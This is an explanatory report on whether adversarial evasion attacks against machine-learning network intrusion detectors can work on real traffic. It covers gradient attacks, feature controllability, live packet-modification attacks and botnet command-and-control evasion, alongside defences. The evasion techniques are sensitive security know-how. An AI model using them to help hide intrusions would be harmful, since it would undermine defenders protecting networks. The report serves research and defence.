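# Why many adversarial attacks on network intrusion detectors cannot be carried out on real networks

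## How flow-based intrusion detectors work and what it means to evade one

A network intrusion detector (NIDS) monitors network traffic and raises alerts on suspected attacks, such as password guessing, the delivery of malicious code, or floods of requests meant to exhaust a server. Older detectors compare traffic with signatures, which are patterns that experts write for known attacks. Many newer ones are built around a machine-learning classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples of benign and malicious traffic to assign new traffic to one class or the other. Machine learning has spread more slowly in practice than in research. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025) report in *Network Intrusion Datasets* that only a fraction of real-world monitoring teams relied on it in the early 2020s.

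Small, deliberately chosen changes to a classifier's input can flip its output. Many papers report that intrusion detectors share this weakness and will label an attack benign if the numbers that describe it are altered slightly. Whether an attacker could produce those altered numbers on a real network depends on where the numbers come from.

### From packets to an alert

Computers on a network exchange data in packets. Every packet has a header, with addresses and control information, and most also carry a payload, the content. The first detectors searched payloads for signs of attack. Encryption has made that much harder, since HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's protocol, hides the content from any device between the two endpoints. An organisation can install a proxy that decrypts traffic for inspection, but Durão, Branco and Vinicius V. (2026) warn in *FlowSH* that such proxies leak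 data and create security risks. Inspecting each payload also takes a great deal of computing power, as Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021) point out in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, and traffic has grown exponentially.

Detectors have therefore come to rely on summaries of traffic. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (El Mahdaouy, Oualil and Ait Yahia, 2026) describes a growing dependence on NetFlow and IPFIX, two standard ways for network equipment to export records of flows. A flow is the set of packets that two endpoints exchange with the same addresses, ports and protocol within a time limit.

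A flow extractor is software that groups packets into flows and computes statistics on them. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (Pekár, Plný and Hynek, 2026) describes the steps. The extractor captures packets at some point in the network and timestamps each one. It reads the source and destination addresses, source and destination ports, and transport protocol from the header, then looks up this combination in a table of open flows. If it finds a match, it updates that flow's counts; if not, it opens a new record. Many extractors also look up the same values with source and destination swapped, so they can recognise replies and keep separate statistics for the forward direction (packets from the side that opened the flow) and the backward direction (the replies).

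A record closes when the connection ends or when a timer runs out. The idle timeout closes it after no packets arrive for a set time, typically 15 to 30 seconds on busy networks and 60 to 120 seconds on quieter ones. The active timeout closes the record of a flow that is still running, usually after 5 to 30 minutes. One long session can therefore produce several records, with the closing packets missing from the first and the opening packets missing from the next.

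The extractor outputs a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes one flow. Typical features cover packet sizes, the gaps between packets, total volume, and header information such as the protocol and control flags. The features need not include any payload content, so the method works on encrypted traffic and can shrink the data by orders of magnitude. However, a harmless request and an exploit can have identical vectors if they have the same length and timing and are answered in the same way.

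The classifier turns the vector into a score, and scores above a threshold trigger an alert. The threshold is hard to set because benign flows vastly outnumber attacks. Goldschmidt and Chudá give the example of a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of benign flows. With one attack for every hundred benign flows, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones. Alerts go to a security administrator's console, where a person decides which ones deserve attention. Some systems also block the suspicious traffic automatically, but many only report it.

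### An example flow

The following flow is an invented example. A client opens a connection to a server, sends two requests and closes the connection.

| Time (s) | Direction | Packet | Payload (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | forward | SYN | 0 |
| 0.05 | backward | SYN-ACK | 0 |
| 0.10 | forward | request | 200 |
| 0.20 | backward | response | 500 |
| 1.00 | forward | request | 100 |
| 1.05 | backward | ACK | 0 |
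| 2.00 | forward | FIN | 0 |
| 2.05 | backward | FIN | 0 |
| 2.10 | forward | ACK | 0 |

TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, uses the control flags SYN, ACK and FIN to open a connection, acknowledge received data and close the connection, respectively. Suppose the extractor counts only payload bytes and keeps the record open until the last acknowledgement.

The flow then has 9 packets, 5 forward and 4 backward, and lasts 2.10 seconds. The forward payloads are 0, 200, 100, 0 and 0 bytes, for a total of 300, a mean of 300 / 5 = 60 and a maximum of 200. The backward total is 500 bytes, all in one packet, and the backward mean is 500 / 4 = 125. The byte rate is (300 + 500) / 2.10, or about 381 bytes per second. The eight gaps between successive packets add up to the duration, so their mean is 2.10 / 8, or about 0.26 seconds. The longest gap is 0.95 seconds. One packet, the 200-byte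 request, contributes to the packet count, the forward total, mean and maximum, and the byte rate.

To train a classifier, researchers need many thousands of such vectors with correct labels. Most public datasets come from test networks because captures from working networks contain confidential data. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)* contains five days of traffic from July 2017, with simulated background activity of 25 users and staged attacks that include password guessing, denial of service and a botnet. The institute used the extractor CICFlowMeter to compute more than 80 features per flow. The dataset remains one of the most widely used benchmarks, despite known errors in its original flow records.

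### Evasion and what the attacker knows

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input so that an already trained classifier mislabels it. An intrusion detector would then label a malicious flow as benign. Poisoning attacks tamper with the training data instead. Researchers classify evasion attacks by what the attacker knows, and the usual definitions come from a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST (2025). A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works. A gray-box attacker is anywhere in between, and might know, for example, which features the detector uses but not its model's parameters.

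The term "black-box" can mislead in this field because it refers only to the attacker's lack of knowledge of the model's internals, not to what the attacker can observe from outside. Apruzzese and colleagues include in their definition the ability to submit samples and see how the model classifies them, a considerable power known as oracle access. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, distinguish black-box attacks that query the detector from those that do not. Some query-based attacks need the classifier's numerical score, while others need only the label.

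An attacker without access to the model's internals can also build a substitute, called a surrogate model, craft changes that fool it, and hope that they fool the real detector too. This often works, because classifiers trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow trained surrogates for two commercial classification services, using the services' answers to only 800 queries. They then crafted inputs that Amazon's service misclassified 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%. An attacker who can't get any answers from the detector has to train the surrogate on data that resembles the detector's training data.

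### Gradient attacks

The most common way to compute an evasive change comes from image recognition. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y is its correct label and θ is the model's parameters. The loss J grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each feature increases. The sign function keeps only the sign of each rate, so every feature with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. Researchers usually rescale the features first, since seconds and bytes have no common unit. If they divide each feature by its standard deviation, ε = 0.1 shifts it by a tenth of a standard deviation.

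Goodfellow and Szegedy's paper also explains why such small steps can change a model's output so much. A linear model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average magnitude m, the attack shifts the sum by ε · m · n, which is large when there are enough inputs, even though each input barely changes. Against an image classifier, an ε no larger than the smallest step in an 8-bit image encoding was enough to change the label.

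Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, adopted as their main test, repeats the step:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The step size α is usually smaller than ε, and the attack recomputes the gradient after every step. The projection Π then returns the result to the set of permitted inputs, typically those in which no feature differs from its original value by more than ε. Both methods need gradients, so the attacker must have white-box access or use a surrogate model. Decision trees have no useful gradient, so attacks on them either reuse changes computed on a neural network or search by repeated queries.

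For images, the formula's output is already a usable attack. Someone who controls an image file can set nearly any pixel to nearly any value without changing the others, and a person still recognises the picture. A flow feature, however, is a statistic that the defender's software computes from packets, some of which the attacker never sent. The attacker cannot edit this statistic directly. To raise the mean forward payload in the example from 60 to 66 bytes, the client has to send different packets, which also affect other features. NIST notes that attacks designed for continuous data such as images yield infeasible examples when researchers apply them unchanged to network data.

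### The claim and four objections to it

Even so, many studies apply the formula directly to the feature vector. This is called a feature-space attack, while a packet-level attack alters the traffic itself. The results can look alarming. In *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks* (2025), elShehaby and Matrawy ran FGSM against neural networks trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a related benchmark. A network with five hidden layers detected 99.9% of attack flows before the change, 24.6% at ε = 0.08 and none at ε = 0.1. A network with one hidden layer still detected 70% at ε = 0.1. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) report an even steeper fall for a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Changes computed on a neural network at ε = 0.01 reduced the forest's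 accuracy from 99.98% to about 27%. The 30 features in that study include a flow's identifier and timestamp, converted to numbers.

Such figures easily lead to the claim this report examines, that attackers can evade machine-learning detectors by making small changes to their traffic. elShehaby and Matrawy defend feature-space testing by arguing that every packet-level attack ends up as some change to the feature vector. That is true, so a detector that withstands every change to the vector within some range also withstands every packet-level attack whose effects stay in that range. But a detector's failure on some vectors doesn't show that attackers can evade it, because they may be unable to produce traffic with those vectors.

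An attack's success can depend on which features it is allowed to change. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) attacked four detectors trained on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, but let the attack modify only 42 of the 82 features, leaving the server's replies and the TCP flags unchanged. At budgets up to ε = 0.2, which let a typical modifiable feature roughly double at most, the random forest still detected 99.7% of attack flows and the weakest neural network 90.9%. At ε = 0.5, that neural network detected only 18.7%, so the restriction did not make every model safe. The two random forests cannot be compared directly because Raj and colleagues used different datasets and scaling. Zaro suspects that the trees hold up because many of their decisions use features the attacker cannot change, but did not test this. The attack also still edited feature vectors,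 with no guarantee that matching packets exist.

Changing a feature vector may not produce a successful evasion, for four reasons. One is that the attacker controls only part of the traffic. In the example flow, the client chooses its own five packets, but the server determines the size and timing of its 500-byte response. An edit to the backward features may therefore require a response that the attacker cannot cause.

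The features also depend on one another. If the same packets take twice as long, the byte rate halves, so no traffic could produce a vector in which only the duration has changed. Faults in the extractor add to the difficulty because the values it records may differ from those an attacker would calculate from the packets.

The altered traffic must also still carry out the attack. If the 200-byte request delivers an exploit, shortening it lowers the maximum payload but may stop the exploit from working. A flood slowed until it resembles ordinary browsing may leave the server running.

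The last objection is that attackers get no feedback. Attacks that search by trial and error need to know how the detector classified each attempt, but its alerts go to the administrator. In their 2026 review, elShehaby and Matrawy treat this as a serious practical limit on query-based attacks, because outsiders have no access to the detector's output. Traffic that would evade the detector may well exist, but an attacker who can't see how each attempt was classified has no reliable way to find it.

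## Why a changed feature vector is not yet changed traffic

A little notation shows where feature-space attacks and real attacks part ways. Let z be the packets of a flow, φ the extractor and h the classifier, so that φ(z) is the flow's feature vector and h(φ(z)) is its label. A feature-space attack looks for a change δ to the vector such that

h(φ(z) + δ) = benign

A real attack needs a change T to the traffic, chosen from the changes the attacker is able to make, such that

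h(φ(T(z))) = benign

The feature vector exists only inside the defender's systems, between the extractor and the classifier, so only someone with access to the detector could add δ to it directly. elShehaby and Matrawy call feature-space attacks highly impractical for this reason. They add that an attacker with enough control of the detector to submit inputs and read the outputs would hardly need gradients, because trial and error would work. An intruder who can overwrite the vector might also be able to suppress the alert. A feature-space attack is therefore best understood as simulating a change to the traffic.

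*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) explains how changing an object's features relates to changing the object itself. It deals mainly with malicious Android apps, but its definitions cover any object that software converts into features, and *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2024) restates them for traffic. The 2019 paper proves that an evasive transformation T of the object can exist only if an evasive feature change δ exists within Ω, a set of limits on how the features may change. The converse does not hold in general. It would hold if, for every δ that Ω allows, the attacker knew a permitted T with φ(T(z)) = φ(z) + δ. Images come close to meeting this condition because an attacker can set each pixel independently.

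The theorem shows that feature-space tests can rule out attacks if the search for an evasive vector is exhaustive. Zaro ran such a search on two tree-based detectors, using an exact optimisation method that does not rely on gradients, and confirmed their high detection rates. But the guarantee holds only within Ω, and real traffic changes can exceed Zaro's limits and can make the server reply differently.

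### Why the extractor cannot run in reverse

φ has no inverse, so an attacker who computes an evasive vector cannot directly derive the packets that would produce it. This is known as the inverse feature-mapping problem.

Many packet sequences can produce the same feature vector. If the client in the example flow sends its 100-byte request first and its 200-byte request second, with the same timing and replies, every feature calculated earlier keeps its value. This ambiguity need not hurt the attacker, who needs only one suitable sequence, but the vector does not show which sequence still carries out the attack. The order of the requests matters if, for example, one logs in and the other uses the resulting session.

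Other vectors describe traffic that cannot exist. No flow has 5.3 forward packets, and no flow with five forward packets totaling 300 bytes has a forward mean of 66 bytes, because the mean must be 60. Gradient attacks easily produce such combinations because they change each feature separately. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), which applied five attacks without any validity rules, acknowledges that such changes can produce records no real flow could generate.

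In *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026) checked whether packet count, duration and the gaps between packets remained arithmetically consistent after an attack. Attacks that edited features directly broke the rules in roughly 44% to 67% of cases. The check seems to be imperfect, because it also flagged up to 47.7% of cases in one category where the researchers had shifted packet times and recomputed the features from those packets, so a matching packet sequence did exist. The figures therefore suggest that inconsistency is common, but they are not a precise rate.

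The extractor also lacks a useful gradient. *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes feature extraction from traffic as neither invertible nor differentiable. Mean packet size changes predictably as one payload grows, but the attacker cannot add a fraction of a packet, and a packet delayed past the idle timeout starts a new record, so the features jump. Image classifiers are easier to attack in this respect because their internal features, though also not invertible, are differentiable, so the gradient can pass back to the pixels.

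Attackers must therefore search for traffic that will evade the detector. Pierazzi and colleagues describe two kinds of search. One alters the object at random and learns from the results, while the other follows the gradient using an approximate inverse of the feature mapping. Han and colleagues use a version of the second, computing a target vector and then looking for permitted traffic whose features come closest to it. The detector may still classify the closest permitted traffic as malicious.

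### What makes a change permissible

Pierazzi and colleagues place four constraints on T, which they collectively call Γ. The most basic is the set of available transformations, meaning the changes the attacker's tools can make. Their Android malware attack, for example, only adds code. On a network, a client can delay its packets, pad or split its payloads and send extra packets, but it cannot edit the server's response.

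The altered object must also keep the behavior the attacker needs. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define equivalence by a set of tests that both versions must pass. For an intrusion, a suitable test would send the altered traffic to a target and check that the attack still works.

Robustness to preprocessing requires the change to survive whatever processing the defender applies to the object before it reaches the model. Formally, A(T(z)) = T(z) for every expected processing step A. For example, image compression can erase a carefully placed pattern of pixels, and a program analyser can remove code that never runs. elShehaby and Matrawy similarly require a change to traffic to survive both feature extraction and the preparation of the features for the model. An attacker gains nothing by altering a feature that the defender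 has dropped.

The remaining constraint, plausibility, is that the result should look genuine to a person who inspects it. To meet it, Pierazzi and colleagues stopped their altered apps from requesting suspiciously many permissions. Plausibility probably restricts attackers less on a network, because an altered photograph has to look like the original, but nobody compares an altered flow with the flow it replaced. *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2024) argues that attackers can change features by much more than image attacks allow, as long as the traffic still carries out the attack. Tests that limit changes to a small ε may therefore underestimate what real traffic changes can do.

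Feature-space limits can express only part of Γ. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) moves 23 of 29 features towards the average benign flow and keeps the results within a plausible range. Such rules remove many absurd vectors, but the paper acknowledges that they do not guarantee a flow that an attacker could produce. For example, a rule that caps the forward maximum does not check whether the remaining bytes still contain an exploit.

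### Side-effect features

Even when an attacker can move the intended feature, the traffic change usually moves others too. Pierazzi and colleagues write the result as

φ(T(z)) = φ(z) + δ + η

where η stands for the side-effect features, the additional changes that arise because the altered object has to satisfy Γ. In the example flow, suppose the attacker wants to raise the mean forward payload from 60 to 80 bytes and leave everything else alone. Padding the first request by 100 bytes achieves the desired mean. Assume that the server ignores the padding and that no packet's timing changes.

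| Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forward total (bytes) | 300 | 400 |
| Forward mean (bytes) | 60 | 80 |
| Forward maximum (bytes) | 200 | 300 |
| Byte rate (bytes per second) | 381 | 429 |
| Duration (seconds) | 2.10 | 2.10 |

The attacker wanted only one of these four changes, and whether the other three help depends on the classifier. A simple classifier might subtract 0.02 from the malicious score for each extra byte of forward mean and add 0.01 for each extra byte per second, with no weight on the other features. The higher mean then lowers the score by 0.40, but the higher byte rate raises it by about 0.48. The flow looks slightly more malicious than before, even though the attacker moved the mean in the direction the gradient indicated. If the weight on the byte rate had the opposite sign, the higher byte rate would have lowered the score too.

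The attacker could try to cancel the unwanted change by stretching the flow from 2.10 to about 2.36 seconds, which would bring the byte rate back to 381. But this would raise the mean gap between packets from about 0.26 to 0.30 seconds, which may also affect the classifier's output.

Side effects come from how the features are computed, so they need not follow the gradient, which depends on what the classifier has learned. Pierazzi and colleagues compare them to a projection step, as in PGD. If δ was already the strongest change within Ω, meeting the stricter limits of Γ cannot strengthen the attack. If δ barely crossed the classifier's boundary, the side effects may push the flow further into the benign region or back across the boundary.

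In their 2024 paper, elShehaby and Matrawy map the traffic changes used in published attacks to the features they would probably affect. Padding alone could alter 11 of the 88 features in a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018. A single long delay, meant to raise the maximum gap between forward packets, could also change the duration, the packet rate, and the total and mean of those gaps. The researchers based the mapping on their knowledge of the features rather than on measurements.

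They also roughly estimate how quickly the conflicts accumulate. If each related feature has an even chance of needing to move in the same direction as the intended one, every additional feature halves the probability that they all agree. This probably overstates the difficulty, because the signs in a trained model are not independent and the attacker needs only the total effect to lower the score.

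Evidence from Android malware suggests that side effects can be manageable. Pierazzi and colleagues inserted pieces of benign apps into malicious ones. They first placed each piece in an almost empty app to measure everything it added, and discarded pieces that made the app look more malicious overall. Apart from apps on which their software failed, they produced an evasive version of every malicious app they tried, typically within minutes. *PAD* (2023) also reports that, in preliminary experiments, side effects did not notably weaken attacks on a similar set of Android features.

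These results do not apply directly to network flows. Most of the Android features record whether an app contains some component, so adding code leaves the existing entries in place, whereas padding a packet changes totals, means and rates together. The attacker also controls the whole app file, and Pierazzi and colleagues assumed full knowledge of the classifier. Still, their attack shows that other methods can still work when there is an obstacle to direct gradient methods.

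### A timing attack that faded in a capture file

One way around the inverse problem is to give the model a representation that software can convert back into packets. PANDA, an attack framework from 2024, does this by turning traffic into images. Each packet becomes a row of 235 bits that encode its addresses, ports, length and the time since the previous packet, and 235 packets form a square image. In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026) used PANDA to test two defences and found a weakness in the attack.

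The researchers attacked an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and reproduce it. They trained it only on benign traffic, so that unfamiliar traffic would give larger reconstruction errors. The data came from household devices such as cameras, televisions and speakers, and the network attacks included port scans and address spoofing. They applied FGSM with ε = 0.5 to the 32 timing bits in each row and left the other 203 bits unchanged.

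While the altered images stayed in memory, their reconstruction errors shifted clearly. Bunzel and Siwakoti then saved the altered traffic as a packet capture file, read it back and computed the errors again. The errors returned almost to their original, malicious values. Bunzel and Siwakoti attribute the loss to the file's requirements that gaps between packets be whole microseconds and that timestamps move forward. They plot the reconstruction errors but give no evasion rates before and after saving, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

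The attack's gradient step can also produce images that correspond to no packet sequence. Adding 0.5 to a bit of 0, or subtracting it from a bit of 1, gives 0.5, but a bit in a timestamp must be 0 or 1. The software that writes the file then has to use some nearby timing instead. The representation is invertible in the sense that every packet sequence can be recovered from its own image, but this does not guarantee that an image altered by the attack corresponds to real packets.

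The altered traffic also remained recognisable. One new defence examined 78,116 windows of traffic in memory, half of them altered, and caught 99.7% of the altered ones. The other examined 2,684 windows read back from capture files. It caught 98.6% of the altered half and raised one false alarm, so the timing changes left traces even after they had lost most of their evasive effect. However, Bunzel and Siwakoti designed both defences around this attack and assumed that the attacker did not know about them.

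The result covers one attack method on one dataset, and the researchers expect that other methods could survive the conversion. Ennaji and colleagues provide some evidence that large enough timing changes can survive it. They shifted packet times in recorded traffic and recomputed the features from the shifted packets. On ransomware traffic, a neural network's accuracy fell from 76.6% to 49.3% as they raised the maximum shift from 0.1 to 1 second. Rounding to the nearest microsecond would barely affect a shift of 0.1 second, which is 100,000 microseconds. The same method had almost no effect on several other attacks in that dataset, including scanning and password guessing. Ennaji and colleagues also worked only with recordings and did not send the shifted packets across a network.

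## The attacker controls only one side of the conversation

How much an attacker can change a feature depends on whose packets are used to calculate it. Under Zaro's rule, attackers control what their own machine sends and when, but not how the victim answers.

### Who sets each feature

The table sorts the features of the example flow, assuming that the extractor captures packets close to the client.

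| Set by | Features |
|---|---|
| Attacker | 5 forward packets; forward payload total (300 bytes), mean (60) and maximum (200); the client's pauses before sending |
| Victim or network | 4 backward packets; backward payload total (500 bytes) and mean (125); delay before each reply (0.05 to 0.10 seconds); the server's TCP window, which is the amount of data it is ready to receive |
| Both | Duration (2.10 seconds); total payload (800 bytes); byte rate (381 bytes per second); mean gap between packets (0.26 seconds) |

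The attacker can change the mixed features, but often more easily in one direction than the other. Of the flow's 2.10 seconds, the client spent 1.85 pausing before its own packets and 0.25 waiting for the server and the network. It can lengthen its pauses until a timeout closes the record. But if it must wait for each reply before continuing, the flow cannot take less than 0.25 seconds, and with the same payloads the byte rate cannot exceed 800 / 0.25 = 3,200 bytes per second. As long as the server returns 500 bytes, the total payload cannot fall below 500 bytes, however the client changes its requests.

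In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, Li (2026) sorted the features of five intrusion datasets in a similar way. An attacker can directly control 101 of the 272 features, and the share ranges from 25 of 82 in one dataset to 14 of 25 in another. Another 80 depend on the remote computer, the network or the monitoring system. Li defines the remaining 91, the indirectly controllable features, as statistics over many flows, such as the number of recent connections to one service. An attacker can shift these by behaving differently for a while.

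Li's attack changes only the features an attacker can directly control and keeps the rest fixed. But the fixed features include some rates and timing statistics of single flows, which in real traffic would change whenever the attacker's bytes or send times changed. Li therefore describes sorting features by controllability as necessary but not sufficient for realistic traffic.

Researchers also disagree about whether an attacker controls some features. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) lists TCP flags and window size among the features an attacker can set precisely, while Zaro leaves both unchanged. The disagreement is partly about tools, since an ordinary program leaves these fields to the operating system, but software that builds its own packets can set them, though the server may reject the result. The smoothing paper also counts the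 gaps between the attacker's own packets as directly controllable, because the attacker schedules them regardless of what the server does. This is true of a flood, but less so of a session in which each request depends on the previous reply.

*A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats both forward and backward packet counts and bytes as modifiable. It argues that attackers can split or pad packets, inject traffic and adjust timing. However, an outside attacker can do these things only to their own packets. In their 2026 review, elShehaby and Matrawy instead class backward counts, bytes and timing as inaccessible because the receiving system's behavior determines them.

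### Indirect influence

A server's replies depend on the requests it receives, so neither view is quite right. In the example flow, the server answered the second request with an empty acknowledgement. If the client had requested a 700-byte document instead, the backward total would have risen from 500 to 1,200 bytes and the backward mean from 125 to 300.

This works only if the server has a document of a suitable size and the attacker knows how to request it. A login service offers much less choice, since it may return the same short refusal to every wrong password. Extra requests also cannot undo earlier replies. One more empty acknowledgement would lower the backward mean from 125 to 100 bytes, but the total and maximum would both stay at 500. The attacker may also be able to delay a reply with a request that triggers a slow database search, but no request can make the reply arrive sooner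 than the network can carry it.

### Changing a flow while it is running

To use indirect influence, an attacker has to predict the server's replies. A feature-space attack avoids this by starting from the record of a finished flow, in which every reply is already known. During a real intrusion, the attacker has to send each packet before knowing how the rest of the exchange will go.

In the example, the client has sent its 200-byte request by 0.10 seconds, so the forward maximum can no longer fall below 200. Suppose the client wants to keep the byte rate at 381 and expects a 500-byte response, but the server returns 900 bytes. The client would have to stretch the flow from 2.10 to 3.15 seconds to compensate, which would also change the mean gap between packets. If the server's last reply is the one with an unexpected size, the client has little left to adjust.

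In *TANTRA*, Sharon, Berend and colleagues (2021) criticise the attack by Han and colleagues because it requires the attacker to prepare all the traffic in advance, so it cannot adapt when the target replies late or differently than expected. Han and colleagues also tested it without an active network connection. *Amoeba* (2023), a method for evading censorship systems that use machine learning, alters packets one at a time instead of preparing them all in advance. It chooses each change for its likely effect on how the censor will classify the complete flow.

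Tan, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Sneaking Through Security*, brought live modification to intrusion detection. Their attack changes only outgoing packets, and it begins by predicting the flow's features with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity. In its simplest form, the filter corrects a forecast with each new measurement:

new estimate = forecast + K · (measurement − forecast)

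The weight K is closer to 1 when the measurement is more reliable than the forecast. In a hypothetical example where the forecast for the backward mean is 100 bytes, the measurement is 125 bytes and K is 0.4, the new estimate is 110 bytes.

A second program then uses the predicted features to choose which of a fixed set of elementary operations to apply to the outgoing packets. It learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and favoring those that lead to more reward. Tan and colleagues use a variant of deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the long-term reward of each available action. A change that achieves little by itself can therefore be the best choice if it makes later changes more effective.

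The attack achieved an evasion rate of at least 64.2% on most of the classifiers and more than 90% on some, so an attacker who controls only one side of a live flow can still evade detection. A defense that adapts the detector's alert threshold improved recall, the share of attacks detected, by at least 76.4%. The learning program also needed a source of reward, and Ennaji and colleagues infer from the design that the program used the classifier's verdicts, which an outside attacker would not normally see.

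*PLAA* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning to alter a flow packet by packet, taking the flow's statistics as input at each step. It adjusts the gaps between packets and may add TCP flags, but it keeps all the original flags to preserve the purpose of the traffic.

### Scoring features by how easily attackers can change them

If attackers can reach only some features, a defender could build a detector from the others. elShehaby and Matrawy developed the Perturb-ability Score (PS) for this purpose. It rates each feature from 0, for extremely hard to change in real traffic, to 1, for easy to change, by taking the geometric mean of five components:

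PS = (PS₁ · PS₂ · PS₃ · PS₄ · PS₅)^(1/5)

- PS₁ is 0 for fields that the connection needs in order to work, such as the protocol, addresses and ports, and 1 for all others.
- PS₂ reflects how many values the feature can take. It is 1 for more than 255 values and falls to 0.5 for a feature with only two.
- PS₃ is 0.5 + 0.5 / 2ᶜ, where c is the number of other features that correlate strongly with this one.
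- PS₄ measures access. It is 1 for forward features and for backward features that closely follow one forward feature, 0.5 for backward features that correlate with several forward ones, and 0 for those with no such link. Features computed across several flows follow the same rule as backward ones.
- PS₅ is 0.5 for statistics that depend on the whole flow, such as means, and 1 for all others.

If any component is 0, the whole score is 0. If the longest gap between forward packets correlates with three other features, its PS₃ is 0.5625 and its other components are 1, which gives a score of 0.89. If the forward mean payload also correlates with three features, it has the same PS₃ but a PS₅ of 0.5, so it scores 0.78. The researchers class scores of 0.87 or more as high, so the gap counts as easy to change and the forward mean as intermediate. The backward mean payload scores 0 unless it correlates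 with a forward feature.

In UNSW-NB15, another widely used dataset, 25 of 47 features score 0, as do 38 of 88 in the corrected CSE-CIC-IDS2018. An attacker can still change some features that score 0, such as the destination address, but packets sent to a different address will not reach the target.

elShehaby and Matrawy then trained four types of classifier using only features that score 0, after removing unsuitable ones such as flow identifiers. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alerts that are correct. It fell by at most 0.003 on UNSW-NB15 and 0.0002 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

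They also used a third dataset, of malware traffic, to test a published attack that pads packets without knowledge of the model. The attack originally worked on two of the four classifiers, with success rates of up to 39.4%. After the restriction, it never succeeded. This was almost inevitable, because padding cannot change the output of a classifier that ignores every feature padding affects. The test therefore supports the scores for padding but provides little evidence about attacks that affect other features.

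The defense works less reliably on a detector that is already trained. When the researchers replaced the easily changed features with typical values without retraining the detector, the attack again never succeeded, but one classifier's F1 score on ordinary traffic fell from 0.99 to 0.44, and it missed about 69% of malicious flows. Further adjustments recovered much of the loss.

Dropping features can reduce accuracy even when the detector is retrained. Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, trained three language models as detectors using only features that an attacker could not change, either directly or through their mathematical links to other features. None of 180 attack attempts altered the remaining features, but accuracy was 7 to 14 percentage points lower than with the full set.

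The two results do not contradict each other, because they come from different models and datasets. elShehaby and Matrawy also keep some information, such as the region of the destination address and the application associated with the port. This may be unusually helpful on a test network because it could reveal which machines the researchers chose to attack. But performance also held up on the malware dataset, where they excluded addresses.

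The score's use of correlation to measure indirect influence is open to question. Forward and backward packet counts may rise together because longer sessions contain more of both, so a correlation between them does not show how far a client can change one through the other. Features computed across many flows score 0 unless they correlate with forward features, whereas Li thinks attackers can influence them. Li's view seems more plausible for counts of the attacker's own connections, which the attacker can lower by connecting less often.

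### When the attacker runs both ends

A score of 0 for a backward feature is also valid only if someone other than the attacker runs the server. This is usually true when an attacker scans a network, guesses passwords or delivers an exploit, but often false after a successful break-in. Malware on an infected computer may connect to the attacker's server to receive commands or deliver stolen files. The attacker's software then produces packets in both directions.

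If the attacker ran both ends of the example flow, the server could delay its 500-byte response or pad it to 700 bytes, which would raise the backward mean from 125 to 175. The attacker could also script the whole exchange in advance, removing most of the uncertainty about later replies, but still could not shorten the network's minimum delay or prevent packet loss. A detector that used backward features instead of forward ones would have little protection against this attacker.

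*DeepRed* (Hajizadeh, Golchin and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for this situation. The framework provides a command-and-control channel, which an attacker uses to direct compromised machines, and is meant to keep that channel open without triggering a machine-learning detector. It generates evasive examples with generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to produce data that another cannot tell from real data. The thesis *Evading a Machine Learning-based Intrusion Detection System through Adversarial Perturbations* also adapted the traffic between botnet malware and its control server to test an existing detector.

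An attacker who steals data does not always control both ends of the connection. If the malware uploads files to a commercial storage service, the service determines the replies. The amount of data also sets a minimum for the total bytes sent, although the attacker can divide the data among many flows.

Attackers who are already inside a network do not automatically control both ends either. A compromised laptop that attacks a company database still receives whatever replies the database produces. If the attacker has also compromised the computer at the other end, the attacker controls the traffic in both directions. A position on the path between two machines gives partial control. Ennaji and colleagues tested a version of their timing attack for a device that can delay packets but cannot send them early. Such a device could also delay a victim's replies, changing the backward timing without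 controlling the server.

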